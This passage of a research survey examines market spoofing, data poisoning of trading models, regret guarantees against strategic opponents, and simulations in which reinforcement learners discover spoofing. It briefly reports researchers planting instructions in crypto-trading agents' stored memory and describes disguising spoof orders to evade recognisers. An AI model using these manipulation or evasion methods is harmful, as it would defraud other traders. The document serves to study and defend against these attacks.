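Specialists are familiar with the idea. *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation* (Wang, 2023), a talk at FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, described spoofing as both an input attack and a way to poison the training of future algorithms. The talk reported no test of the poisoning, but it did report simulations in which spoofers mislead traders that estimate their chances of trading from a memory of recent orders. This is poisoning only if those estimates count as parameters rather than inputs, and the simulations, discussed later,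 were not designed to separate the two.

*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) describes the closest experiment with neural networks. The experiment used ABIDES, a program that simulates a stock market with many kinds of trader. The victims were three reinforcement-learning programs, one developed by an industrial partner. The attacker was a fourth program, which learned to harm a victim by trading in the same market but could not alter the victim's data or code.

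The attack did serious damage. These are averages over three versions of the market, with 50 simulated trading days in each:

| Victim | Reduction in the victim's returns | Attacker's loss of its own portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline program | 88% | 17% |
| Ensemble of three methods | 74% | 26% |
| Industrial program | 67% | 40% |

Only 10 to 18 per cent of the victims' losses came from trades directly with the attacker. The rest came from bad decisions the victims made in the altered market.

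Ataiefard and Hemmati trained the victims first, saved the best versions, and only then trained the attacker against them, so the attack was not poisoning. They suggest the attacker succeeded by creating order books unlike those in the victims' training, which makes this an input attack.

They also conclude that the attacks were cheap, because the attackers' percentage losses are smaller than the victims'. This is doubtful, because the victims' losses appear to be a share of their usual profit, while the attackers' are a share of their starting money. Both sides started with the same amount, so the attacker of the industrial program lost less money than its victim only if the victim normally made about 60 per cent or more on its starting money in a single day. The attacker was also trained on the victim's internal probabilities for each action, which no outsider would see.

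A proper test of poisoning would have to let the victims in such a market keep learning, then measure whether an attacker's early losses lead to larger profits later. Nothing about the simulator seems to prevent this.

### What the Dutch regulator says about poisoned data

The AFM is more worried than this evidence alone justifies. Its April 2026 report lists poisoned data as a risk to capital markets as a whole. It calls data poisoning and related manipulation "among the most critical threats to AI reliability and trustworthiness", and warns that a single targeted attack could set off a chain of effects within seconds.

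The examples in the report concern text, not order flow. The main one is a 2025 analysis by the company Profound of 680 million citations by AI systems. It found that Google's AI Overviews cite the discussion site Reddit more than authoritative sources, and that Reddit supplies over 6 per cent of citations by the search engine Perplexity. The AFM infers that someone could plant false content on such sites and so corrupt trading models that take in AI-generated text. That is plausible, but Profound's analysis did not examine any trading model.

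In another example, a false post on X in April 2025 claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. The S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7 per cent to a gain of 3.4 per cent within minutes, before the White House denied the story. If algorithms contributed to the swing, the post misled them through their current inputs. The AFM's account contains no evidence that the post changed what they had learned.

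In the example most like poisoning, academic researchers planted malicious instructions in the messages and logs that autonomous cryptocurrency-trading programs store as long-term memory. The instructions continued to influence the programs' decisions. This lasting effect resembles that of poisoning, but the attack changes stored text rather than the model's parameters.

The AFM cites no case of a trader poisoning a model through order flow. It proposes that market-abuse surveillance cover the news, posts and other data that feed trading models, because it expects manipulation to spread beyond orders and company announcements.

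## When can a patient opponent exploit a learner with low regret?

Some online learners have a mathematical guarantee that limits their regret, whatever data they receive. Regret is how much worse a learner did than if it had repeated the best single action throughout. The guarantee limits how much the learner can lose even when someone manipulates the data, but an opponent who plans ahead can still take most of the profit that the learner could have made.

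### What low regret means

Suppose a learner picks one of k actions in each of n rounds, and afterwards sees what every action would have paid. Its external regret is

total payoff of the best single action - the learner's total payoff.

A learner has low regret (called "no regret" in the literature) if this gap, averaged over the rounds, shrinks to zero as n grows, for every possible sequence of payoffs.

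Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains the standard method, exponential weights. The learner picks each action with a probability proportional to (1 + e)^(U/h), where U is the action's total payoff so far, h is the highest possible payoff in one round and e is a learning rate. With a well-chosen e, the expected regret per round is at most

2h × √(ln k / n).

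With three actions, that is 21 per cent of h after 100 rounds and 2.1 per cent after 10,000.

The randomness is essential. If a program always picks the action with the highest total so far, an opponent who knows this can make the chosen action pay 0 and the other actions pay 1 in every round. The program earns nothing, although at least one action would have paid in half the rounds or more.

Exponential weights is a mean-based method, which favours whichever action has done best so far. Formally, a learner that plays T rounds is mean-based if, whenever an action's total reward trails another's by more than gT, the learner picks that action with probability at most g, where g shrinks to zero as T grows. Many popular low-regret methods are mean-based.

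Swap regret is a stricter measure than external regret, which compares the learner's payoff only with what it would have earned by playing the same action in every round. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action, for instance "do nothing whenever I bought, and buy whenever I sold".

The opponent's benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the highest average payoff a player can get by committing to a fixed strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, before the other player chooses a best response. Under mild conditions, an opponent can get almost this much from any low-regret learner by playing that strategy and waiting for the learner to adapt. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked when the opponent can get more.

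### An opponent that switches halfway

Their example is a small game in which the opponent chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. The first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff and the second is the learner's:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The 0.1 replaces a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer.)

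The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the opponent loses 2 per round. If the opponent plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. To keep the count simple, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far and breaks ties in the opponent's favour. A randomised mean-based learner behaves almost the same way in a long game.

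| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Opponent's total | Learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501 to 550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | -50 |
| 551 to 1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |
| All | | | 900 | 0 |

The opponent averages 0.9 per round instead of 0. With the shrinking payoff that Deng and colleagues use, the average approaches 1.

Mid has a total of -500 after the first half of the game. From round 501 onwards it is the best response to Bottom, but it gains only 1 per round, so it needs the whole second half to catch up with Right. Because of earlier losses that are no longer relevant, the learner avoids Mid, the action that would stop the opponent.

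A manipulator might do something similar to a market maker that learns how to respond to heavy buying. First the manipulator arranges for the price to fall after heavy buying, so that the market maker loses money when it raises its quotes. Once the market maker has stopped raising them, the manipulator buys heavily in earnest. This resembles data poisoning, except that in the game the opponent gives up nothing during the preparation.

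The opponent's plan also relies on the learner having a long memory. If the learner in the example counted only the last 100 rounds, it would switch to Mid after 51 rounds of Bottom, and the opponent would have earned 82 by then instead of 900. Trading firms that give most weight to recent data are therefore less exposed to this particular plan. But a learner with such a short memory has high regret in some situations.

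Deng and colleagues describe the opponent's task as a control problem. A mean-based learner's next action depends almost entirely on each action's total payoff so far, so the opponent has to steer those totals. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that finding the best complete plan against a given learner can be computationally hard, although the Stackelberg value is easy to compute. An opponent can still profit without the best plan, as the crude switch halfway through shows.

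### When the opponent cannot do better

The learner in the example has no external regret. Over the 1,000 rounds, always playing Left would have earned -450, and always playing Mid or always playing Right would have earned 0, the same as the learner earned. But its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 1 more in each of the last 450 rounds by replacing Right with Mid.

A learner with low swap regret can't be in this position for long. Over the rounds in which it played Right, the opponent played some mixture of Top and Bottom, and low swap regret means that Right was close to the best response to that mixture. The same holds for Left and for Mid. In each group of rounds, the opponent therefore gets about what it would get by committing to a fixed mixture against a learner that responds well, which is at most the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues use this to prove that the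 opponent's average payoff cannot stay above that value.

Programmers can protect any low-regret learner by converting its method into one with low swap regret. A learner with only two actions doesn't need the conversion, because low external regret then implies low swap regret. But a trading program that can buy, sell or do nothing has three actions, so low external regret doesn't guarantee low swap regret.

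The opponent also can't beat the Stackelberg value, on average, in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number. Low regret gives the learner at least as much as its best fixed response would earn against the opponent's average behaviour, and the opponent gets only the rest of the fixed total.

This result ignores gains that grow more slowly than the number of rounds, and these may not be negligible. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, studied zero-sum games against a broad family of learners that includes exponential weights. An opponent who knows the game and the update rule can typically extract an extra amount proportional to the larger of

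1/s and sT,

where s is the learner's step size and T the number of rounds. A learner with a small step takes a long time to abandon bad actions, and the opponent profits from each of them in the meantime. A learner with a large step overreacts, and the opponent can keep it swinging between actions.

Over T rounds, the learner's best step size is about 1/√T, which limits the opponent's extra gain to the order of √T. For a million rounds, that is about 1,000 times the stake in one round, multiplied by a constant that depends on the game. With a step size of 0.1, the same formula gives 100,000 times the stake, multiplied by the same constant. A trading firm that keeps its step size large to follow a changing market could therefore give up a steady amount per round, even in a zero-sum game.

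### Which case does trading resemble?

Suppose a market maker sells a share at 100.01 and the price a minute later is 100.03. Measured against the later price, the buyer has gained 2 cents and the market maker has lost 2 cents. Trading measured this way is zero-sum, so low regret should be enough to protect a learner from exploitation.

Low regret also directly limits how much a trading program can lose. A market maker can always earn 0 by quoting prices so far from the market that nobody trades with it. Low regret means doing almost as well as the best fixed action, so the market maker's total loss can't exceed its regret, whether or not the game is zero-sum. The learner in the example had the same protection, since playing Right always earned 0. An opponent can therefore take the profit that such a learner would have made, but can't keep draining its capital. Auctions give the clearest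 example. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) recounts an earlier result that an auctioneer can take the entire surplus of a bidder who uses a mean-based method, so the bidder only breaks even.

This protection has two limits. Hartline points out that the standard theory assumes an action affects only the payoff in its own round. In trading, a share bought now can cause a loss an hour later. The guarantee also protects the learner only if regret is measured in trading profits. A forecasting model with low regret on prediction error may predict manipulated prices accurately and still lose money trading on them.

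Real trading also isn't exactly zero-sum. If each side pays the exchange a fee of 0.1 cents per share, the two sides together lose 0.2 cents when they trade and nothing when they don't. Small departures like this add little to what the opponent can gain. The argument that Deng and colleagues use for constant-sum games also shows that if the two payoffs add up to a constant give or take x, a low-regret learner still limits the opponent to an average of at most 2x above the Stackelberg value. With these fees, the payoffs add up to −0.1 cents give or take 0.1, so the fees could add at most 0.2 cents per share to that limit.

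Inventory costs can be larger. A market maker that already holds too many shares may gain from selling some below their expected future price, because it no longer bears the risk of holding them. The buyer gains too, so the trade is no longer zero-sum.

The largest difference arises when the opponent can profit at the expense of third parties. Suppose the opponent also holds derivatives that gain €1,000 for every cent the share price rises. A one-cent rise might cost the market maker €3 and earn the opponent €1,000 from a third party. The limit of 2x is useless in that case, and only low swap regret still guarantees that a patient plan earns no more than a fixed strategy. Even that guarantee doesn't stop the manipulation if the fixed strategy is profitable.

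### Is it bad to be exploitable?

Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, object that being exploitable need not mean suffering regret. They went through the same example for any mean-based learner, assuming the worst payoff whenever its choice was uncertain. Its average loss per round was at most

1.5√g + 2g,

which vanishes as the game gets longer and g shrinks. Since the best fixed action earns 0, its regret is low as well. They conclude that such learners are better described as predictable than as exploitable.

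The calculation is correct, but it is better evidence that external regret is a weak measure than that the learner is safe. In the 1,000-round version, the learner forgoes 450 by not playing Mid. Also, not every mean-based learner has low regret. Durmann and Kleber give an example in which two actions take turns yielding a reward, and a learner that follows the totals too closely picks the wrong one almost every time. They also prove that a standard method, suitably tuned, is mean-based and has low regret.

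A stronger defence is that manipulation sometimes helps the learner too. In the example, the learner earns 0 on average both at the Stackelberg strategy and when the opponent switches halfway, so by that comparison it loses nothing when the opponent gets its 900. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report that in some contract problems both sides earn more when the learner uses a manipulable method.

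Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare learning methods across all possible opponents. One method dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every opponent and clearly more against some. In many games, another method dominates exponential weights and its relatives. No method dominates one with low swap regret, which is a good reason to use one when the opponent's aims are unknown. But many other methods are also undominated, and the method that dominates exponential weights often does not have low swap regret.

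Low swap regret can even be a disadvantage. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, studied two players who both use low-swap-regret algorithms. In almost every game without a stable pair of single actions, at least one player would earn significantly more by committing to its Stackelberg strategy instead.

To exploit a learner, the opponent has to know the learner's payoffs, and finding the right strategy by trial and error can be slow. Brown and colleagues give a game in which the number of rounds needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner is mean-based, but only polynomially if the learner has low swap regret. The slow response that makes a mean-based learner easier to mislead also makes it harder to study. Studying a learner is probably easier in markets, because order book data are public.

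### Regret guarantees for market makers

The results so far concern abstract games. *Market Making without Regret* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of regret to a market maker. In each round, the market maker posts a buying price B and a selling price A. A trader arrives with a private valuation V, sells if V is at or below B, buys if V is above A, and otherwise leaves. The market price M then becomes known, and the market maker immediately closes its position at that price. It earns M - B if it bought and A - M if it sold.

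If the market maker buys at 99.99, it earns 1 cent if the market price turns out to be 100.00 and loses 4 cents if it turns out to be 99.95. Regret is the difference between the total profit the best fixed pair of prices would have earned and the market maker's own total. The pair can be fixed as distances from a reference price that moves with the market.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues designed a method whose regret after T rounds is at most proportional to T^(2/3), and proved that no method can do fundamentally better with the same information. The method works if traders' valuations are spread smoothly instead of clustering at particular prices. It also works without smoothness if all rounds are statistically alike and the valuations contain no information about the market price. When neither condition holds, low regret is impossible in general. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues see this as support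 for practitioners' view that market makers benefit from uninformed traders.

These guarantees become useful only after many rounds. For uninformed traders, with prices scaled to run from 0 to 1, the proof shows that regret over T rounds is at most 102 × T^(2/3). A market maker that never trades has regret of at most T, so the proven bound is better only after about 1.06 million rounds, though the method may do better in practice.

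The market maker in this model sees only whether each trader bought, sold or left. Maran and Restelli (2026), in *Online Market Making and the Value of Observing the Order Book*, let the market maker also see the order book, which reveals a trader's valuation whenever no trade takes place. Vischi, Stradi and Marchesi (October 2026), in *Optimal Regret for Online Market Making with Limit Order Book*, used this information to lower the regret to roughly √T. Their result holds even if an adversary chooses the market prices after seeing the market maker's earlier quotes, but the valuations must still come from a single fixed distribution.

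If an adversary controls the valuations as well, every method can have regret of at least T/6, even when the market maker sees everything after each round. The proof uses a shrinking range of prices:

1. Start with the range from 1/3 to 2/3. In every round, keep either the lowest or the highest third of the current range, at random.
2. With equal probability, send a trader whose valuation is the bottom of the new range and set the market price to 1, or send one whose valuation is the top and set the market price to 0.
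3. A fixed pair of prices inside the final range buys from every trader of the first kind and sells to every trader of the second kind. It earns about 1/2 per round.
4. The market maker can't know which third will survive, and earns at most 1/3 per round on average.

The difference is 1/6 per round. However, the construction is a poor model of manipulation, because nobody trying to make money would trade the way its traders do. They sell an asset worth 1 for about 1/2, and pay about 1/2 for an asset worth 0. The market maker can make a healthy profit from them; it just makes less than it could have with hindsight.

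The construction also needs prices of unlimited precision, because the range becomes three times narrower in every round. But on a real exchange, prices move in ticks. Suppose the market maker chooses among 20 prices around a reference price, and the market price stays within the same 20. There are 210 possible pairs of quotes, so the market maker can use exponential weights directly. If it sees every valuation, the formula at the start of this section limits its regret to about 0.18 ticks per round after a million rounds, whatever the traders and the market price do.

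A more realistic danger comes from the assumptions behind the √T result. The result assumes that orders in the book honestly state what traders are willing to pay and come from a distribution that never changes. A spoofer's order misstates what the spoofer is willing to pay, and the spoofer can change it at any time. The model also lets the market maker close every position immediately, at no cost and without moving the price. In the Oslo case, the shares traded too thinly for Timber Hill's program to have relied on this. Vischi and colleagues prove useful facts about learning to set prices, but they don't show that a market maker using their method would withstand a manipulator who can build up the market maker's inventory.

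### When both sides profit from a higher price

A learning market maker and the traders it deals with may also distort prices without either exploiting the other. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a market with two learners, a maker that sets how far the price moves in response to purchases and to sales, and a taker that chooses how much to trade. Each learner represents one whole side of the market, and neither can borrow money or sell shares it doesn't own.

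Both try to increase the value of their cash and shares at current prices. Trades take place at the expected next price, so neither side expects to profit from the trade itself. Each side's expected gain is simply

expected price rise × shares held.

Suppose the maker holds 400 shares and the taker 600, and the price is expected to rise by 1 cent. The maker then expects to gain €4 and the taker €6. Foscari and colleagues split these gains into a shared part and a competitive part. The shared part is €5 for each side, half of the total €10 gain. The competitive part is €1, which the taker wins and the maker loses. As long as both sides hold shares, the shared part is larger than the competitive part, so both benefit from a rising price.

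The learners therefore tend towards a market in which purchases raise the price and sales hardly lower it. For example, if purchases and sales are equally likely, and a purchase raises the price by 2 per cent while a sale lowers it by 1 per cent, the price drifts away from its fundamental level by about 0.5 per cent per trade on average. Foscari and colleagues prove that a common learning method, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that increases the expected gain, reaches such a state in finite time under certain conditions on its noise. The learners don't communicate, and they would still have the incentive if they planned for the long run instead of the next trade.

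The result depends on traders having shares to hold. In prediction markets, every position that gains from a higher price has a matching one that loses, so the shared part is zero and the model predicts no lasting overpricing.

Low regret would not prevent this outcome, because neither learner is making a mistake by its own measure. But the gains exist only on paper, since the two sides together can't turn their shares into cash without another buyer. The model also leaves out outsiders who, like the Oslo traders, could exploit such lopsided price impact with a round trip. Foscari and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and propose testing whether overpricing is more common in markets where the participants hold shares than in those where every gain has a matching loss.

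## What happens in simulated markets when traders adapt to spoofing?

Spoofing works only on traders who use the order book. If they lost enough money to it, they could start ignoring the book, and spoofing would stop working. Recorded market data can't show whether this would happen, because the recorded traders' behaviour is fixed, but a simulated market can. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) simulates a market in which traders choose between strategies that use the book and strategies that ignore it. In most versions of this market, some traders kept using the book even with a spoofer present, so the spoofer could keep misleading them.

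### Two kinds of trader

In the simulated market, traders buy and sell one asset over 10,000 time steps. The asset's underlying value fluctuates at random but tends to return to 100,000. Either 28 or 65 ordinary traders take part, and each visits the market about once every 200 steps. On each visit, a trader receives a noisy estimate of the asset's value, withdraws any old order, and posts a new one to buy or sell a single unit. Traders also have private reasons to hold more or less of the asset, so a trade can benefit both sides.

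Some traders use a strategy that economists call zero intelligence. They ignore the history of orders and set their price by taking their own valuation and demanding a random profit. For example, a trader who values a unit at 100,300 and draws a profit of 200 offers to buy at 100,100.

Other traders use recent orders to estimate the chance that the market will accept a given price. For an order to sell at price P, the estimate is

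(A + B) / (A + B + R).

A is the number of sell orders at P or higher that traded, B is the number of buy orders at P or higher, and R is the number of sell orders at P or lower that failed to trade. The trader then chooses the price with the highest expected gain, which is the profit at that price multiplied by the estimated chance that the order trades. The trader's memory covers the last two to eight trades, depending on the version.

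Suppose a seller who values a unit at 96 is choosing between asking for 98 and asking for 100. The table uses invented counts, first without a spoofer and then with 20 additional buy orders that a spoofer posted at 100:

| Price | A | B | R | Estimated chance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 98, with spoof | 5 | 24 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.93 |
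| 100, with spoof | 1 | 21 | 4 | 0.85 | 3.38 |

The seller would have asked for 98 but now asks for 100.

### How far did the spoofer move prices?

The spoofer arrives at step 1,000 and keeps a buy order for 200 units one price step below the best buy price. Each side of the book normally holds only about 12 units in the small market and 30 in the large one. The spoofer has no fill risk because it reacts instantly and always moves its order before anyone can trade with it.

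Wang and Wellman tested nine environments, which differed in how much the asset's value fluctuated and how accurately traders could observe it. They ran each market with and without the spoofer under the same random events, and repeated this 20,000 times. Prices rose in every environment that included book readers. Judging by the scale of their chart, the average rise in the small market was at most about 40, or 0.04 per cent of the price.

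The rise was smaller in the market with more traders. Similarly, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) later found that spoofing was much less profitable and less harmful to others in simulated markets with high liquidity.

When most traders read the order book, the price rise from spoofing grew over time. Misled traders posted orders at higher prices, which seemed to confirm the false belief to other book readers. When most traders ignored the book, their orders partly corrected the error and the effect faded.

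The book readers lost money because of the spoof. The other traders gained, but by less, so the total gains from trade fell. The book readers' combined losses were modest, at less than 2 per cent of the largest total gain the market could have produced, again going by the charts.

The spoofer did not gain much either. To measure its profit, Wang and Wellman had it buy when somebody offered the asset below its long-run value, wait 1,000 steps, and sell when somebody bid above that value. This strategy makes money even without spoofing. Spoofing during the wait raised the average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 (2 per cent) in the small market and from 46.3 to 50.5 (9 per cent) in the large one. These gains are small, even though the spoof order was enormous and never executed by accident. A spoofer with more units to sell would presumably earn more.

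### Who still reads the book?

Wang and Wellman let traders choose among eleven strategies, four of which use the order book. They simulated many mixtures of strategies, recorded what each strategy earned, and searched for an equilibrium, a mixture in which no trader could earn more by switching. To keep the number of mixtures manageable, they approximated markets of 28 or 65 traders with games of four or five players.

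Without a spoofer, at least some traders used the order book in 16 of the 18 combinations of environment and market size. The exceptions were two small markets in which the asset's value fluctuated most and traders could observe it fairly well. Their order books were thin, and past orders predicted future prices poorly.

The researchers then added the spoofer and searched again. Generally, fewer traders read the order book, but in most environments some still did. Total gains from trade were usually lower than without a spoofer, but markets with book readers still generally produced larger gains than markets without them.

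It makes sense that some traders keep reading the order book. Most orders in it are genuine, and a trader who ignores the book to avoid being misled by a spoof order also loses the information in the genuine ones. Each trader who stops reading it also weakens the spoof, because fewer orders then repeat the false signal, which makes the book more useful to the traders who still read it. In Williams and Skrzypacz's theory, suspicion likewise weakens spoofing but doesn't necessarily end it.

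Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended this work in a journal article. In the 2023 talk at FINRA, Wang said its main findings were that spoofing distorts prices, reduces the share of traders who learn from the order book and lowers total gains.

The equilibrium depends on which strategies the traders can choose from, and Wang and Wellman consider this the most important limitation of their analysis. A trader who reads the order book but discounts suspicious orders might do better than one using any of the eleven strategies. In Wang and Wellman's preliminary tests, traders who read the book were harder to mislead when they gave recent orders more weight. The spoofer always follows the same strategy, even when the other traders have changed theirs.

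During a run, book readers update their estimates from the last few trades, but they keep using the same formula. This makes them closer to frozen models with a short memory than to online learners, so the spoof is an input attack. Between runs, traders can switch to a different strategy, much as a firm might replace a program that loses money. No trader gradually adjusts a model's weights in response to false data, so we can't use the simulations to measure how well poisoning works.

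Spoofing does resemble poisoning in one way. Misled traders post orders that mislead others, so a false belief could outlast the spoofer's own orders. Wang and Wellman didn't measure how long such a belief would last, because the spoofer never stops in their main price comparison.

### Hiding part of the book

An exchange could also make spoofing harder by showing traders only part of the book. In the book from the first section, the best buy price is 100.00. If the exchange hides the best price on each side, a spoofer who wants to post at 99.99 can no longer see whether genuine orders at 100.00 would execute first. If there are none, the next market order to sell will execute against the spoofer's order.

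In the talk, Wang reported that this method, called cloaking, reduces the effect of manipulation and exposes the manipulator to the risk of trading, but gave no figures. Cloaking probably also has a drawback, because book readers raised the total gains from trade in the earlier simulations, and hiding prices takes away some of the information they use.

Wang also reported that traders who read the order book were more robust to spoofing when they left selected orders out of their estimates, and that they remained competitive in markets without spoofing. According to Wang, manipulation is also less frequent and less effective when an exchange collects orders and matches them at intervals instead of continuously.

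### What if the victims can't adapt?

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) simulates a market in which the victims of spoofing never change their strategy. The market contains 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 traders who buy below and sell above their own estimate of the asset's value, and 10 fast traders who predict prices from the imbalance in the order book.

Byrd first added a hand-coded spoofer, which buys shares, spoofs to raise the price and then sells them. The imbalance followers lost more as the misleading orders got larger, up to a limit. Within the range tested, the orders' distance from the best price made no difference.

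Then Byrd replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement learner that was rewarded only for trading profits, minus a small cost per message to the exchange. It could buy immediately, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell everything, cancel its orders, move them to follow the market, or do nothing. None of these actions is spoofing by itself. The table gives average daily profits in dollars after training, for different sizes of the learner's waiting buy orders:

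| Order size (shares) | Learner | Fastest imbalance follower | Each other imbalance follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 23,644 | 63,851 | -118,565 |
| 1,000 | 100,450 | 20,455 | -293,520 |
| 1,250 | 119,480 | -73,265 | -499,619 |
| 1,500 | 120,997 | -101,012 | -546,697 |
| 2,000 | 96,195 | -143,260 | -614,292 |
| 2,500 | 61,764 | -214,718 | -756,587 |

For comparison, a learner that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing made about $405 a day, and the slower imbalance followers lost about $1,776 each.

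Above 1,500 shares, larger misleading orders hurt the victims more but earned the learner less. Byrd attributes the learner's occasional catastrophic losses to misleading orders that executed by accident. Such accidents cost more when the orders are larger, which may explain the lower earnings.

With orders of 2,500 shares, the ten imbalance followers together lost about $7 million a day. The learner earned less than 1 per cent of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the order book. Wang and Wellman also found that such traders benefited from spoofing. Victims of spoofing can therefore lose far more than the spoofer gains, at least when they keep trading on the same signal.

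A real firm that lost $750,000 a day would switch the program off, but the imbalance followers in this simulated market have no way to stop. The dollar amounts are therefore best read as results for a trading rule that nobody supervises.

Byrd's learner found spoofing without instructions, but the task was not very hard. Byrd had already confirmed that a fixed spoofing strategy using the same inputs and actions would make money. The learner had to find the right sequence of actions from a few options, and one option moved its waiting orders along with the market, as a spoofer needs to do.

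### Can training discourage spoofing?

Byrd next tried to stop the learner from spoofing by training a neural network to recognise spoofing sequences. The training data came from 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions each, about 3 per cent of them from the handwritten spoofer. The network's only inputs are whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buy or the sell side. In test data with about 17,000 spoofing sequences, it missed one and raised 36 false alarms.

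The recogniser gives each sequence a score p between 0 and 1. Byrd used this in two ways. One multiplies the reward for a profitable sale by 1 - p, so that suspicious profits count for less. The other makes the learner less likely to choose an action that would make its recent history look like spoofing. The table shows the results, in dollars per day:

| Learner | Average score | Learner's profit | Each slower imbalance follower |
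|---|---|---|---|
| Few actions, unable to spoof | 0.000 | 405 | -1,776 |
| All actions, no recogniser | 0.755 | 61,764 | -756,587 |
| Lower reward for suspicious profits | 0.072 | 19,987 | -86,130 |
| Lower chance of suspicious actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | -83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the last two learners remained profitable without learning to spoof. That conclusion seems too optimistic, because the final column shows that the imbalance followers still lost almost 50 times as much as they did against the learner that was unable to spoof.

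Some of the extra profit of about $20,000 a day may be legitimate, because these learners could post waiting orders and the restricted one couldn't. But some may also have come from less frequent spoofing, or from a form of manipulation that the recogniser misses. Byrd acknowledges that the method can discourage only behaviour that the recogniser detects.

A manipulator could also evade a recogniser deliberately. In the FINRA talk, Wang described a program that altered a spoofer's orders until they resembled a market maker's, with smaller quantities on both sides of the book. The disguised spoofer moved prices less and ran a higher risk of having its orders filled. So a recogniser may limit the damage from spoofing even when it fails to detect it.

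### Would a market maker's program learn to spoof?

In the model of optimal selling described earlier, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang gave the trader the option to spoof. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas asked when a market maker's program would learn to spoof on its own. They worked out the best strategy and assumed that the program eventually finds it, rather than studying a particular learning method.

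At each step, their market maker can post a small or a large order at the best price on either side, send a market order, or do nothing. It cancels any unexecuted order before the next step. Its goal is to maximise the long-run total of

trading profit - a × inventory²,

with later amounts counting for less. The number a measures its aversion to holding shares or owing them. Cartea and colleagues count a large buy order followed by a sell order at the next step as spoofing, and likewise the reverse.

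They prove that the best strategy includes spoofing for some range of a if large orders can tilt the book and two conditions hold:

1. Sell orders fill more easily the more buy-heavy the book is, and buy orders fill more easily the more sell-heavy it is.
2. Sell orders fill more easily than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and less easily in a sell-heavy one.

To test the conditions, Cartea and colleagues used Nasdaq data from April 2023 for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, with steps of half a second, one second and five seconds. They report that both conditions held in every case. (One of the published figures for Tesla breaks the first condition, but only by 0.0001.)

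Spoofing can raise a market maker's chance of completing a trade. For Cisco stock, a sell order at the best price had a 6.7 per cent chance of filling within five seconds when the book was sell-heavy, and a 17.7 per cent chance when it was buy-heavy. Suppose a market maker wants to sell one share within ten seconds and the book is sell-heavy. If the book stays that way, two five-second attempts without spoofing give it a 13 per cent chance. If it spends the first five seconds making the book buy-heavy with a large buy order, a single attempt in the next five has a 17.7 per cent chance.

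In a sell-heavy book for Cisco, the large buy order had an 18.5 per cent chance of executing, which would leave the market maker with another share. A market maker that is highly averse to holding inventory therefore does not spoof, while a more tolerant one spoofs more often. Spoofing is also less attractive when the gap between the best buy and sell prices is narrower, because there is less to gain from trading with limit orders.

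Sometimes the market maker prefers the large order to execute. It has then bought at the best buy price and can quickly resell at the higher best sell price, because the book is buy-heavy. In one example for Amazon, the supposed spoofing was profitable only in this situation. It's debatable whether this is spoofing, since the market maker is willing to trade. García Arenas (2025) accepts this distinction in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, using "quote-based manipulation" for the whole family of strategies and "spoofing" only for cases in which the trader prefers the order not to execute.

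The Nasdaq test is weaker evidence than it sounds. The two conditions require little more than that buyers be more active when the book is buy-heavy, which is true of many stocks. When both conditions hold, spoofing is optimal for some value of a, but Cartea and colleagues don't estimate the values that real market makers use.

Their main model also assumes that a large order always leaves the book tilted at the next step, even though the market maker has cancelled the order by then. They argue that other traders react with a delay and add orders on the same side. When they relax the assumption, the result still holds for most of the stocks if the large order leaves the book tilted between 50 and 80 per cent of the time, but Cisco and Intel require between 80 and 96 per cent. That seems demanding for five-second steps, since the earlier estimates for Intel implied that a buy-heavy book lasted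 only 1.2 seconds on average.

### Two learners in one market

Cartea and colleagues also put two such market makers in the same market, the first ten times as averse to holding inventory as the second. In one version, each learned its strategy alone and then kept it fixed. In the other, they started from those strategies but continued to learn in each other's presence.

The paper compares both versions with market makers acting alone, but it appears to print the results for that baseline in the wrong order. As printed, the same market maker with the same starting inventory has two different averages. The numbers become consistent if the row lists all three results for the first market maker, followed by all three for the second. The table uses that order. It gives the average number of spoofing sequences in 50 one-second steps for Cisco, with the first market maker's number before the second's:

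| Starting inventories | Each alone | Together, fixed strategies | Together, after further learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 33.0, 36.5 | 37.1, 37.1 | 20.1, 36.5 |
| 4 and 4 | 13.9, 11.6 | 14.7, 12.6 | 0, 13.0 |
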